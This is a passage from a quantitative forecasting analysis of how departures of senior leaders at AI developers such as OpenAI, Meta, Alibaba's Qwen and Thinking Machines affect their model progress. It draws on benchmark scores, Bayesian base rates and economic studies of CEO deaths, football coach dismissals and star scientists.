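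Meta's case is different because it brought in Wang in June 2025, after Llama 4 had failed, and put him above the people who had been running its models. LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a founder of its research laboratory, left later that year. He had not been directing Llama, and his exit was part of the same overhaul, so it is better to count the two events as one. Counting them separately would add a second No based on the same model, Muse Spark.

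Muse Spark beat Llama 4 and, by Meta's own figures, came within five points of Google's best model on one science test. So Meta's progress did not halt, and as far as anyone can tell, the company did not fall further behind. It is unclear how much credit Wang deserves, because a better result after Llama 4 would be expected from regression to the mean under almost any leader.

### Two cases that have not run their course

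Alibaba's Qwen team may become the most useful case, because its parent company kept funding it after its leader and several senior colleagues left. Junyang Lin, who led Qwen, announced his departure on 4 March 2026. The heads of coding and post-training also left, as did several younger researchers, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set up a task force led by himself and two senior technologists and promised more investment in AI.

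Qwen then went half a year without a permanent head. *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the technology chief of Alibaba's cloud business stood in at first, and that Alibaba then merged Qwen's unit with another laboratory under Wu's direct control. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reports several rounds of reorganisation before Dayiheng Liu took over. Liu had joined Alibaba in 2021 and had been running pretraining, post-training and coding since Lin's exit. He first appeared in public as head of Qwen on 22 September.

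Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 3 August, five months after Lin left (TechNode, *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters*, 2026). Its strongest version ranked seventh on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index and first on its index for agents. Liu said that the model had spent over a month improving its own training with almost no human help, which raised its Artificial Analysis score from 40 to 45. Alibaba has a motive to advertise this, but a halt now looks very unlikely. Whether Alibaba will lose rank remains open until March 2027.

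Rumours make such a case harder to follow. In November 2026, Alibaba denied that Qwen's post-training chief, Zhou Hao, had left and said it would sue the publisher of the claim, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). A forecaster who counted every reported exit as evidence would have included this disputed one.

Thinking Machines Lab, the company Murati founded after OpenAI, lost several members of its founding team in January 2026. Murati fired co-founder Zoph, and OpenAI hired him the same week along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two more researchers were leaving, and that another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta a few months before. The company had raised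 about $2 billion but had released no model of its own. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI might have been trying to spoil Murati's next round of fundraising.

If so, it did not work. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reports that Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy a gigawatt of computing capacity, and that by July it employed about 200 people, more than it had after the departures. On 15 July it released its first model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters and says it is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company does not meet the first condition for the count, because in January it had no earlier model to beat. Its recovery does show that a small developer can release a large model within six months of losing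 several co-founders.

Adding Qwen to the count now would be a mistake, because a halt question can settle as No on the day a better model appears but can settle as Yes only after the full year. A forecaster who adds recent cases as soon as they settle will add the good outcomes first, which makes the base rate look lower than it is. Adding Qwen would change the count from 3 halts in 6 cases to 3 in 7.

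### Working out the rate

Three halts in six cases is 50%, but six cases are so few that the true rate could be far from that. One standard way to express the uncertainty is to treat the chance of a halt, $p$, as an unknown number between 0 and 1, to start by regarding every value as equally likely, and to let the cases shift the odds. After $k$ halts in $n$ cases, the result is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of $p$ now is:

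$$
p \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k+1),\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}
$$

Starting with every value equally likely is equivalent to adding one imaginary halt and one imaginary non-halt to the record. With 3 halts in 6 cases, the distribution is Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 4/8, or 50%.

A 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the distribution. For whole-number cases like these, the probability that $p$ lies below some value $x$ equals the probability of at least $k+1$ successes in $n+1$ trials that each succeed with probability $x$. Here that means at least 4 in 7:

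$$
P(p<x)=\sum_{j=4}^{7}\binom{7}{j}x^{j}(1-x)^{7-j}
$$

Trying $x=0.184$ gives $0.0218+0.0029+0.0002+0.00001\approx0.025$, so the lower end is 18%. Beta(4, 4) is symmetric, so the upper end is 82%. The base rate is therefore somewhere between about one in five and four in five of such leadership changes ending in a halt.

Loss of rank also occurred in 3 of 6 cases, at the same three companies, so the interval is the same. OpenAI did not lose rank after either exit, because GPT-5 had the highest ECI score when it was released and a shrinking lead does not count as falling behind.

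Slowdowns are much harder to count. The three companies that halted cannot also have slowed down. Judging whether the three that carried on slowed down requires index scores for the 24 months before each change. For OpenAI, those months reach back to 2022, before GPT-4, when its models were tested on few of the benchmarks now in use. None of the three has a documented slowdown, but a slowdown can't be ruled out for any of them. If none slowed down, the estimated probability of a slowdown among developers that survive the change is 1/5, or 20%. If one did, the estimate is 2/5, or 40%, with an interval from 7% to 81%. These cases alone provide very little evidence for a base rate of slowdowns.

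The rate for halts also depends on which cases stay in.

| Cases counted | Halts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 of 6 | 50% | 18–82% |
| All six, with Inflection judged to have carried on | 2 of 6 | 38% | 10–71% |
| OpenAI's two exits treated as one | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% |
| OpenAI left out | 3 of 4 | 67% | 28–95% |
| Only developers near the frontier: Inflection, OpenAI twice, Meta | 1 of 4 | 33% | 5–72% |
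| Licence-and-hire deals left out | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–60% |
| Licence-and-hire deals left out, OpenAI's exits treated as one | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1–71% |

There is a good argument for counting OpenAI's leadership exits of May and September 2024 as one case. The twelve-month periods after them overlap by nearly eight months, and o3 settles whether progress slowed in both. The company's investors, chips and most of its staff were also the same, so the second exit adds little independent evidence.

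Leaving out the licence-and-hire deals changes the estimate most, from 50% to 20%. Leaving out small companies would give the same result, because the three small companies in the count are the three that signed such deals. So we cannot tell from these cases whether the companies halted because they were small or because of the deals. Thinking Machines is some evidence that being small is not enough to cause a halt, since it lost people without a licence deal and kept going. Covariant, a robotics company, is weaker evidence that the deals do not cause a halt. Amazon made a similar deal with it in 2024, and Lazzaro reported a few weeks later that it would continue to develop models, but this was only a plan.

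The 20% deserves suspicion for another reason. There were no halts among those three cases, so the whole of the estimate comes from the imaginary halt that the method adds at the start. A different and equally respectable starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a halt and half a non-halt instead, and gives 12.5%. The upper end of the interval is easier to check by hand. With no halts in three cases, $P(p<x)=1-(1-x)^4$, and setting this to 0.975 gives

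$$
x=1-0.025^{1/4}\approx 1-0.398=0.602
$$

Three clean cases are compatible with a true rate of 5%, and also with a rate of 50%.

The six cases are exits that reporters found dramatic enough to cover, at developers they already followed, so they are not a random sample either. The list would miss a laboratory that quietly replaced its head of research and carried on, which makes the slowdown rate too high, and a small one that closed unnoticed, which makes it too low. Nobody has counted either kind of omission. All six cases also date from 2024 and 2025, when investors were putting record sums into the leading developers, and a count from a period with less investment might show more slowdowns.

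### Money or people?

In the table, all three cases without a backer that kept paying ended in a halt, and none of the three with one did. Three halts can be distributed among six cases in 20 ways, so if they had fallen at random, the chance of this split would have been one in 20. For so small a table, that is fairly strong evidence of a link between continued funding and avoiding a halt.

However, the same six rows support the view that the chief executive matters most exactly as well as the view that money matters most. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each lost their chief executive, while OpenAI kept Altman through both of its 2024 exits and Mark Zuckerberg stayed in charge of Meta. The share of researchers who left gives much the same split, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired researchers in groups, while OpenAI lost a few senior people from a much larger staff.

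The money explanation is also fragile because it depends on how Inflection is scored. Inflection received a reported $650 million from Microsoft, and a scorer who didn't know the outcome might have recorded that its money stayed. The count would then be one halt among the four companies with a backer and two among the two without. Both companies without a backer would be among the three halts by chance in 4 of the 20 possible distributions, so this pattern would be too weak to be useful evidence.

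Evidence from outside the table suggests that money matters more than whether the chief executive stays. Adept and Character.AI both named the cost of training as a reason for stopping, and Inflection had no working business. Qwen lost the man who had built it and the heads of two of its main technical teams, but its parent's money enabled it to produce a new model in five months. Thinking Machines lost people, then made an agreement with Nvidia, and then produced its first model. However, the chief executives of Qwen's parent and Thinking Machines stayed, so these two cases don't rule out the possibility that losing a chief executive slows progress.

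Separating the effect of losing a leader from the effect of losing funding would require a case in which a laboratory's top leader leaves while its backer keeps paying, or the backer withdraws while the leader stays. Google DeepMind's change of leadership in August 2026 is close to the first pattern, but it is too recent to count. Until a case like that has run for a full year, the better starting point for a developer whose parent is still paying is about 20%, the estimate from the group with no halts in three cases, rather than the 50% for all six. The interval for that group runs up to 60%, so fairly modest evidence should be enough to move a forecast a long way from 20%.

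## Using evidence from companies, science and sport

Six leadership changes at AI developers are too few to show how much a leader affects progress. Economists have measured the effects of losing leaders at thousands of companies, in thousands of small scientific fields and in several football leagues. Their estimates range from no effect when a football club loses its coach to a 60% fall in sales when a Norwegian start-up loses its founder. A frontier developer with a rich parent company resembles a football club more than a start-up. When one leader leaves, a forecaster can reasonably assume that the developer's progress will be 0–10% slower than usual.

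These studies are useful mainly because they separate the effect of a leader's exit from the effect of the trouble that often comes before it, which isn't possible with the AI cases. Some compare organisations that lost their leader with similar ones that had the same bad spell but kept theirs. Others look only at exits unrelated to results, such as sudden deaths.

### Football coaches and regression to the mean

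A systematic review, *Effects of changing the head coach on soccer team's performance*, reports that 87 of the 120 coaches in Brazil's top football league between 2012 and 2017 lost their jobs during a season. Clubs typically dismiss a coach at a low point, after results have declined for about two months or twenty games. Results then tend to improve, and the new coach gets the credit.

In *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams*, Jan van Ours and Martin van Tuijl used 14 seasons of the top Dutch league to test whether replacing the coach improves a club's results. They used bookmakers' odds to estimate how well each club should have done, which let them distinguish underperforming clubs from those that had merely met strong opponents. They then compared clubs that changed their coach with a control group of similarly placed clubs that did not.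 Both groups improved afterwards, so the change of coach did not explain the recovery. Van Ours later repeated the analysis for eight seasons in England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France. According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Sacking a manager mid-season usually pointless, says Jan van Ours*, he again concluded that results would probably have improved anyway.

Heuer, Müller and colleagues (2011), in *Usefulness of Dismissing and Changing the Coach in Professional Soccer*, reached the same conclusion for the German league using a statistical model of each team's underlying strength. Dismissing a coach in mid-season had basically no effect, and neither did changing coaches between seasons. They also examined how much the effect varied, because a few excellent appointments could cancel out a few terrible ones in the average.

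The clubs' recovery is regression to the mean. A very bad spell usually includes some bad luck, such as injuries or a missed penalty, so clubs that act at its lowest point will improve on average, whatever they do.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose that developers' true yearly gains on the ECI average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of developers have a true rate between 10 and 14. Luck, such as a failed training run or a release that slips past the deadline, adds or subtracts from each year's gain with a standard deviation of 4. (These spreads are invented, because nobody has measured them.) Averaging two years halves the variance of the luck, from 16 to 8. If a developer's average gain over two years is $x$, the best estimate of its true rate is

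$$
12+r\,(x-12),\qquad r=\frac{2^2}{2^2+4^2/2}=\frac{4}{12}=\frac13
$$

Only a third of a developer's difference from the average rate of progress reflects the developer itself, so one that gained 6 points a year for two years probably has a true rate of about 10. If its board then replaces the head of research and the new head makes no difference, the expected gain next year is still 10 points, two-thirds more than before. Even if the new head slowed progress by 2 points a year, the expected gain would be 8 points, and the change would look like a success.

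Conversely, when a leader leaves after a good spell, the departure looks more harmful than it is. A developer that gained 18 points a year probably has a true rate of 14, so its progress is likely to drop by over a fifth even if the departing leader contributed nothing. The table shows the chance that each developer would gain less than three-quarters of its earlier trend in the following year if leaders did not matter. These chances come from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4.3, which combines next year's luck with the remaining uncertainty about the true rate.

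| Yearly gain before the exit | Expected gain in the next year | Three-quarters of earlier trend | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 24% |
| 18 | 14 | 13.5 | 45% |

Predictions that a successful laboratory will slow after a star leaves will therefore often be correct even when the departure didn't cause the slowdown. A forecaster should start from the row that fits the developer's recent record, then estimate how much the departure changes the forecast.

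All this depends on how much of the bad spell was luck. If a developer did badly because it had too few chips, and it still has too few, next year will be bad as well, and the new leader will look worse than he or she is. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found this pattern among venture-backed start-ups. Those that replaced a founder went on to do worse than others, apparently because they were weaker to begin with. To remove that bias, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from leaving to work for a competitor. These changes altered the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to any one start-up's results. With this method, they found that replacing a founder improved performance.

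So poor results before a leader's exit can make the successor look better or worse than they are. To tell which, the forecaster has to find out why the results were poor. A single model that failed in training suggests bad luck, while two years of losing out to rivals for chips suggests a problem that will continue under the successor.

### Chief executives who fall ill or die

An illness removes a leader whether the company is doing well or badly. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared each firm's results under the same chief executive as that person's time in hospital varied. A ten-day stay cut operating profitability by 5.8%, from about 8.6% to 8.1% at the average firm. Investment and growth in assets also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Time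 away from work was much longer than the hospital stay itself. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, compared with seven for those who had no stay.

Poor company performance might still cause the illness through stress, or a chief executive might put off treatment until business is slow. Bennedsen and colleagues got similar results when they kept only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and again when they kept only the deadliest ones, for which few people would delay treatment. They also found that a company's current performance did not predict its chief executive's later hospital stays.

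The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went to hospital. A chief scientist probably belongs in that group, though few Danish firms had anyone whose work mattered as much to the product as a chief scientist's does at an AI developer. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, used deaths instead of illness. Firms did worse after the death of a chief executive or a chief executive's close relative, but not after the death of a board member.

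Fee, Hadlock and Pierce have the strongest evidence on the other side. They studied 8,615 firms from Compustat, a database of company accounts, between 1990 and 2007, and picked out changes of chief executive that followed a death, ill health or, in some tests, an ordinary retirement. Their summary, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), reports no significant abnormal change afterwards in growth, investment, debt or profitability. The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (2013), reports that company policies did change a great deal after other exits, such as dismissals, and changed more where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. The paper takes this as a sign that boards pick a new chief executive partly to get a new policy. If so, a change of direction after a dismissal results from the board's decision as much as from the new leader's character. Meta's decision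 to put Alexandr Wang in charge of its models looks like an example.

Both results can be true. A Danish chief executive in hospital usually had no replacement, since the researchers saw no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around the stays, whereas Fee and colleagues looked at companies where a successor had taken over. The Danish effect was also large in family firms and firms without a board, where nobody else could easily take charge. Companies seem to do worse when the top job is empty than when someone new holds it, which is a reason to pay attention to how quickly an AI developer names a successor. But "no significant change" could still mean a modest loss that the data could not detect.

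Large effects in both directions can also average out to near zero. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examined what happened to companies after their chief executives died. Many of the deaths moved the share price sharply up or down, and these price reactions predicted how the companies later performed. Share prices tended to rise when elderly chief executives died. A forecast about an AI developer should therefore give some probability to the developer progressing faster without its leader.

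### Founders of small companies

The loss of a founder does far more damage. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2013) studied Norwegian companies set up between 1999 and 2007. They matched each of 341 companies whose majority-owning founder died with a similar company, started in the same year, whose founder lived. Relative to the matched companies, sales fell by about 60% and employment by about 17%, and the survival rate two years after the death was about 20 percentage points lower. The damage grew over time, so it was more than a temporary disruption, and companies almost ten years old suffered about as much as new ones.

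Their published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), extends the work to nearly 1,500 deaths and again reports that larger start-ups lost 60% of their sales. Among small start-ups, the damage came mainly from companies closing. Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* explains that the new sample covers 73,000 companies and that an entrepreneur is defined as anyone who began with at least 10% of the shares.

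The 60% is a poor guide to a frontier developer, because many of these companies were tiny and one person was both the main owner and the manager. In the 2013 figures, the effects were about half as large when the person who died had owned exactly half of the shares, and about a quarter as large for smaller shareholders. A quarter of 60% is 15%, and even that comes from companies with few employees to take over the work. The head of research at a laboratory inside Google or Meta owns no controlling stake, and the parent company would keep funding the laboratory if that person left.

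Two findings point the other way. In a later draft, Becker and Hvide (2015) report that the effects appeared stronger in industries with better-educated workers, more research spending and faster sales growth, all of which describe AI well. The Danish hospital study also found clear effects in fast-growing businesses and in industries with highly educated staff. Losing people below the top can also hurt a company. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used records of all American start-ups to show that the premature death of a non-founder who had joined in the first year made the company considerably smaller. This result is more relevant to a developer such as Thinking Machines, which lost several members of its founding team, than to OpenAI.

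### Star scientists and their colleagues

Whether research slows after a leading researcher leaves is more relevant to forecasting AI progress than what happens to profits and sales. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compares nearly all of their 5,267 co-authors at American medical schools with similar researchers whose eminent co-author had not died. The co-authors' output, weighted by how often the journals they published in are cited, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

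The loss grew year by year and became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. The economists suggest that colleagues could keep using the star's last ideas for a while, and that many would feel the absence only when they next applied for a grant, since grants typically last three to five years.

Co-authors working on topics close to the star's lost most. People who had written many papers with the star, or had done so recently, lost only slightly more than others, and the difference was not significant. The star's connections to the committees that award research money did not matter either. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. If the same holds at an AI developer, a leader's departure would mainly harm people who pursue the same line of research, and would do much less harm to those who merely report to the leader.

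A star's death can also make room for others. In a later study, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, used 452 deaths and looked at whole subfields, which they defined by the topics of papers. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with similar subfields whose star lived, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes together imply a small rise, of about 5%:

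$$
0.11\times(-20.7\%)+0.89\times 8.6\%\approx 5.4\%
$$

The direct estimate for all papers was 5.2%, too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the new papers came from people who had not worked in the subfield before. These papers drew on newer research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The newcomers seem to have stayed out earlier because they were unwilling to challenge a leading figure in the subfield, as the star had not usually blocked them by controlling money or journals.

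This finding is about a whole field, and a developer is only one competitor in its field. If the outsiders in AI work for rival companies, the same process would leave the field's progress intact, but the developer would lose its rank. If they work on other teams at the same developer, the leader's exit could help the developer, because a new leader may give chips to an approach that the old one had no interest in. The study of medical schools does not show that this happens inside companies.

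*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how German scientific output responded to the loss of human capital, when the Nazi government dismissed scientists, and to the loss of physical capital from wartime bombing. A 10% loss of human capital reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

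Yet although universities lost the output of the people they dismissed, the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that the number or quality of their colleagues affected their work. This fits the American result, in which working on the same topics mattered but working in the same building did not. It also makes a general collapse of morale or method seem less likely after a famous person leaves.

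### What carries over to an AI developer

Studies of founders' deaths should overstate how much a leader's departure harms an AI developer's own progress. A founder who dies cannot hand over projects or answer questions, but most leaders of AI developers leave after an announcement, with a successor named, and some stay on in another role. However, leaders who leave can start a competitor or hire former colleagues, as the founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines did after leaving OpenAI. Studies of deaths and hospital stays don't capture this, so they probably understate the risk that the developer will fall in rank among its competitors.

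A large developer can lose any one researcher more easily than a small developer can, but it makes very few large bets. If 30 biologists in a university department each run a research programme, a bad decision by one of them ruins one programme. At an AI developer, one person may decide what goes into the next big training run, so that person's poor judgement can spoil a year's work for everyone. A leader who actually makes that decision therefore matters more than the developer's headcount suggests.

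Waldinger's comparison of people and equipment is the result that transfers least well to AI developers. A mathematician in 1933 needed little more than a library, but a frontier developer without chips cannot train a competitive model, however good its staff. The AI companies that stopped training their own large models mostly blamed the cost. Azoulay and colleagues similarly warn against applying their findings on life-science subfields to "big science" such as particle physics. Life scientists work in many small, nearly independent groups, whereas the need for expensive equipment concentrates particle physics in a few large teams. Frontier AI looks much more like particle physics than the life sciences.

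The delay of three to four years must be shorter in AI, where developers release new models several times a year and old ideas lose their value quickly. Nobody has measured how much shorter. If the ideas a departing leader has already passed on stay useful for a year, a forecasting question that covers 12 months will mostly miss the damage, and one that covers 24 months will catch part of it. AI developers may also replace a missing idea sooner, because a rival publishes it or a new recruit brings it.

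### How large an effect to borrow

The evidence supports a range of 0 to 10% for the loss in a developer's yearly rate of progress after one leader leaves, as long as its funding continues and it names a capable successor. The lower end comes from the football clubs and from Fee and colleagues. The figures of 5 to 8% for scientists' collaborators and 5.8% for Danish firms fall inside the range, although equating percentage losses in profits, papers and ECI points is a judgement. For a group of senior researchers leaving together, 20% is a reasonable pessimistic figure, close to the fall in collaborators' papers within a star scientist's own subfields. The 60% figure applies only to small companies that depend on one owner.

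The lower half of the range is more plausible over twelve months, because the departing leader will have planned much of what the developer releases in that time. A forecaster might use 0 to 5% for the first year and 5 to 10% for the second, and should allow perhaps a one-in-five chance that the change helps the developer. That last figure is a guess based on the companies whose share prices rose when their chief executives died.

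Applying these percentages to the earlier example gives a forecast. For the developer with an ordinary record, which had gained 12 points a year, the chance of gaining less than three-quarters of its trend is 24% if the exit has no effect. That chance rises to 29% if the exit lowers the developer's true rate by 5%, 34% if it lowers it by 10%, and 44% if it lowers it by 20%. These reductions apply to the developer's ordinary chance of a bad year. They should not be added to a base rate from past leadership changes, such as the 20% for AI developers that signed no licence-and-hire deal, because that rate already includes any harm the exits did.

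An effect of this size has little influence on rank, because ten per cent of 12 points is 1.2 points a year, well short of the 3-point threshold for losing rank. The developer would lose rank only if the exit coincided with a strong year for a rival, or helped to cause one.

The same 1.2 points would be almost invisible in the record of a single developer, where luck moves the yearly gain by about 4 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% level of significance, when results vary around their expected value with standard deviation $\sigma$, a researcher needs about

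$$
n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.8\times4.3}{1.2}\right)^2\approx 100
$$

leadership changes. AI developers have so far provided six, so the size of the effect will have to come from other fields for some years yet.

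## Measuring progress from benchmark results

OpenAI is the best case for testing whether benchmark scores can show how leaders' departures affect a developer's progress. It lost senior researchers twice in 2024 and kept releasing models, most of which Epoch AI has scored on one scale. OpenAI's best score rose faster after the departures than before, but the whole field sped up at about the same time. In the year after the September 2024 departures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained almost the same number of points. If a developer's progress fell by half, a forecaster would usually need scores from more than a year of its releases to be confident that it had slowed.

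### OpenAI before and after its exits

A developer's rate of improvement is the gain in its best ECI score divided by the number of years the gain took. The scores below come from an Epoch AI table that runs to December 2025, except the last, 166, which comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| From | To | Points a year | Leaders lost in that time |
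|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: 125.8 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024: 127.3 | 1.4 | Altman, for a few days in November 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024: 127.3 | o1-preview, September 2024: 135.2 | 18.7 | Sutskever and Leike, May 2024 |
| o1-preview, September 2024: 135.2 | o1, December 2024: 142.3 | 26.8 | Murati, McGrew and Zoph, September 2024 |
| o1, December 2024: 142.3 | GPT-5, August 2025: 150.0 | 12.1 | None in the count |
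| GPT-5, August 2025: 150.0 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 166 | 14.9 | None in the count |

Altman was dismissed during the thirteen months with almost no gain, but an absence of a few days can't explain a stretch that long. The highest rate, 26.8, covers only 96 days, during which OpenAI finished a model it had already previewed. The lowest rate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, many times wider than the 1.5 points gained.

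The slowdown question is whether a developer gains less in the twelve months after an exit than three-quarters of its yearly trend over the previous 24 months, which avoids relying on such short stretches. When Sutskever left on 14 May 2024, OpenAI's best score was 128.3, up from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 two years earlier, a trend of 4.9 points a year. OpenAI gained 18.4 points over the next twelve months. When Murati's group left on 25 September 2024, the trend was 8.3 points a year, and OpenAI gained 14.8 over the next twelve months. Both gains were well above the threshold, so the answer is No in each case. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, but both answers would still be No if it were 104.3, the bottom of its interval.

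Meta is the only surviving developer in the count whose pace is in doubt. Its best score rose from 109.0 to 132.7 in the two years before Alexandr Wang took over in June 2025. To avoid a slowdown, Meta needed to reach about 141.6 within a year, slightly less than o1 had scored in December 2024. By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark came close to the leading models of April 2026, so it almost certainly reached that score. With no slowdowns in three cases, the estimated base rate is 20%.

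OpenAI released its most recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the same two models top the ECI. Artificial Analysis uses a different scale from the table above, so the 5-point gain can't be added to it, but OpenAI was clearly still improving two years after the exits.

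### The whole field sped up

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best score from any developer began to rise 90% faster than before. That was a month before Sutskever left OpenAI, and it roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. The acceleration therefore doesn't show that the exits helped OpenAI.

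Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation by fitting eight kinds of curve to early scores and checking how well each one predicted later scores. A pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. Their scores rose by 5.8 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, and by 16.4 points a year from o1-preview to GPT-5, which are both reasoning models.

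The exits could have sped up progress only if they made reasoning models arrive sooner, which is unlikely. OpenAI had worked towards o1 for years, and Sutskever was one of o1's main contributors.

Rivals' scores over the same dates are a better comparison than OpenAI's earlier scores, because the arrival of reasoning models affected all the developers. This table gives each developer's best score at the start and end of the twelve months after each exit.

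| Twelve months from | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | 128.3 → 146.8 (+18.4) | 126.6 → 141.6 (+15.1) | 116.7 → 144.0 (+27.4) |
| 25 September 2024 | 135.2 → 150.0 (+14.8) | 130.0 → 143.8 (+13.8) | 132.3 → 146.2 (+13.9) |

Google's 27.4-point gain is mostly due to a coincidence of timing. Epoch AI's table dates Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.3, ten days after Sutskever's announcement, so the gain is measured from an earlier model. Measured from Gemini 1.5 Pro, it is only 11.7 points.

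Anthropic also sped up. In the twelve months before September 2024, OpenAI gained 9.4 points and Anthropic gained 10.8, measured from Claude 2. After the exits, OpenAI's yearly gain rose by 5.3 points and Anthropic's by 3.0. That difference disappears if Anthropic's earlier gain is measured from Claude Instant, an older model with a higher score but no release date in the table. Because the result depends on the choice of starting model, the comparison can't settle whether the exits did any good or harm.

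In the second year, from September 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI gained 16 points and Anthropic gained about 20, which cut OpenAI's lead from 6 points to 2. This could be delayed damage from the exits, but OpenAI's own rate of progress did not fall, so that explanation holds only if OpenAI would have gained more under its old leaders. Anthropic also had its own reasons for speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, summarises a METR investigation that put Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at about twice its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI systems doing AI research.

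The answer to the rank question depends heavily on the date. OpenAI led its best rival by 2.9 points when Murati's group left and by 2.6 a year later, so the answer after 12 months is No. By the end of December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That was a shift of 4.9 points against OpenAI since the departures, so the answer after 15 months would have been Yes. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led again, so the answer after 24 months is No.

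### How long a slowdown takes to show

A developer's releases never sit exactly on a straight line, so some apparent slowdowns are only noise. If a forecaster fits a line through several releases, the standard error of its slope measures how far the estimated rate typically falls from the true one:

$$
\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}
$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of each release in years, $\bar t$ is the average date, and $\sigma$ is the scatter, meaning the typical distance between a model's score and the line. OpenAI set a new best score seven times from o1-preview to GPT-5.2. A straight line fitted to those seven models has a slope of 12.8 points a year and a scatter of 1.8 points, so the calculations below assume a scatter of 2.

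Suppose a developer's true rate falls from 15 points a year to 8, and it releases four models at equal intervals in the six months after the exit. The releases come at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from the average date. In years, the squares of those distances add up to 0.139, so

$$
\text{SE}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{0.139}}\approx 5.4
$$

A drop of 7 points is only 1.3 times this error, too small to distinguish from luck. If the same four releases cover twelve months, the error halves to 2.7. The forecaster's estimate of the earlier rate also has an error, about 1.9 if it comes from seven releases over fifteen months, like OpenAI's. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. The table gives the chance of detecting the slowdown if the forecaster announces one only when the drop exceeds 1.96 combined errors, the usual 5% test.

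| Releases after the exit | Error of the new rate | Combined error | Chance of detecting the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in 6 months | 5.4 | 5.7 | 23% |
| Four in 12 months | 2.7 | 3.3 | 57% |
| Nine in 16 months | 1.5 | 2.4 | 83% |
| Six in 20 months | 1.4 | 2.3 | 85% |

To have at least an 80% chance of noticing that a developer's pace has almost halved, a forecaster needs 16 months if the developer releases a model every two months, and 20 months if it releases one every four. Releasing models twice as often shortens the wait by only four months, because the length of the period matters more than the number of models in it. With four releases in a year, a rate calculated from only the first and last has an error of 2.8, barely more than the 2.7 from using all four.

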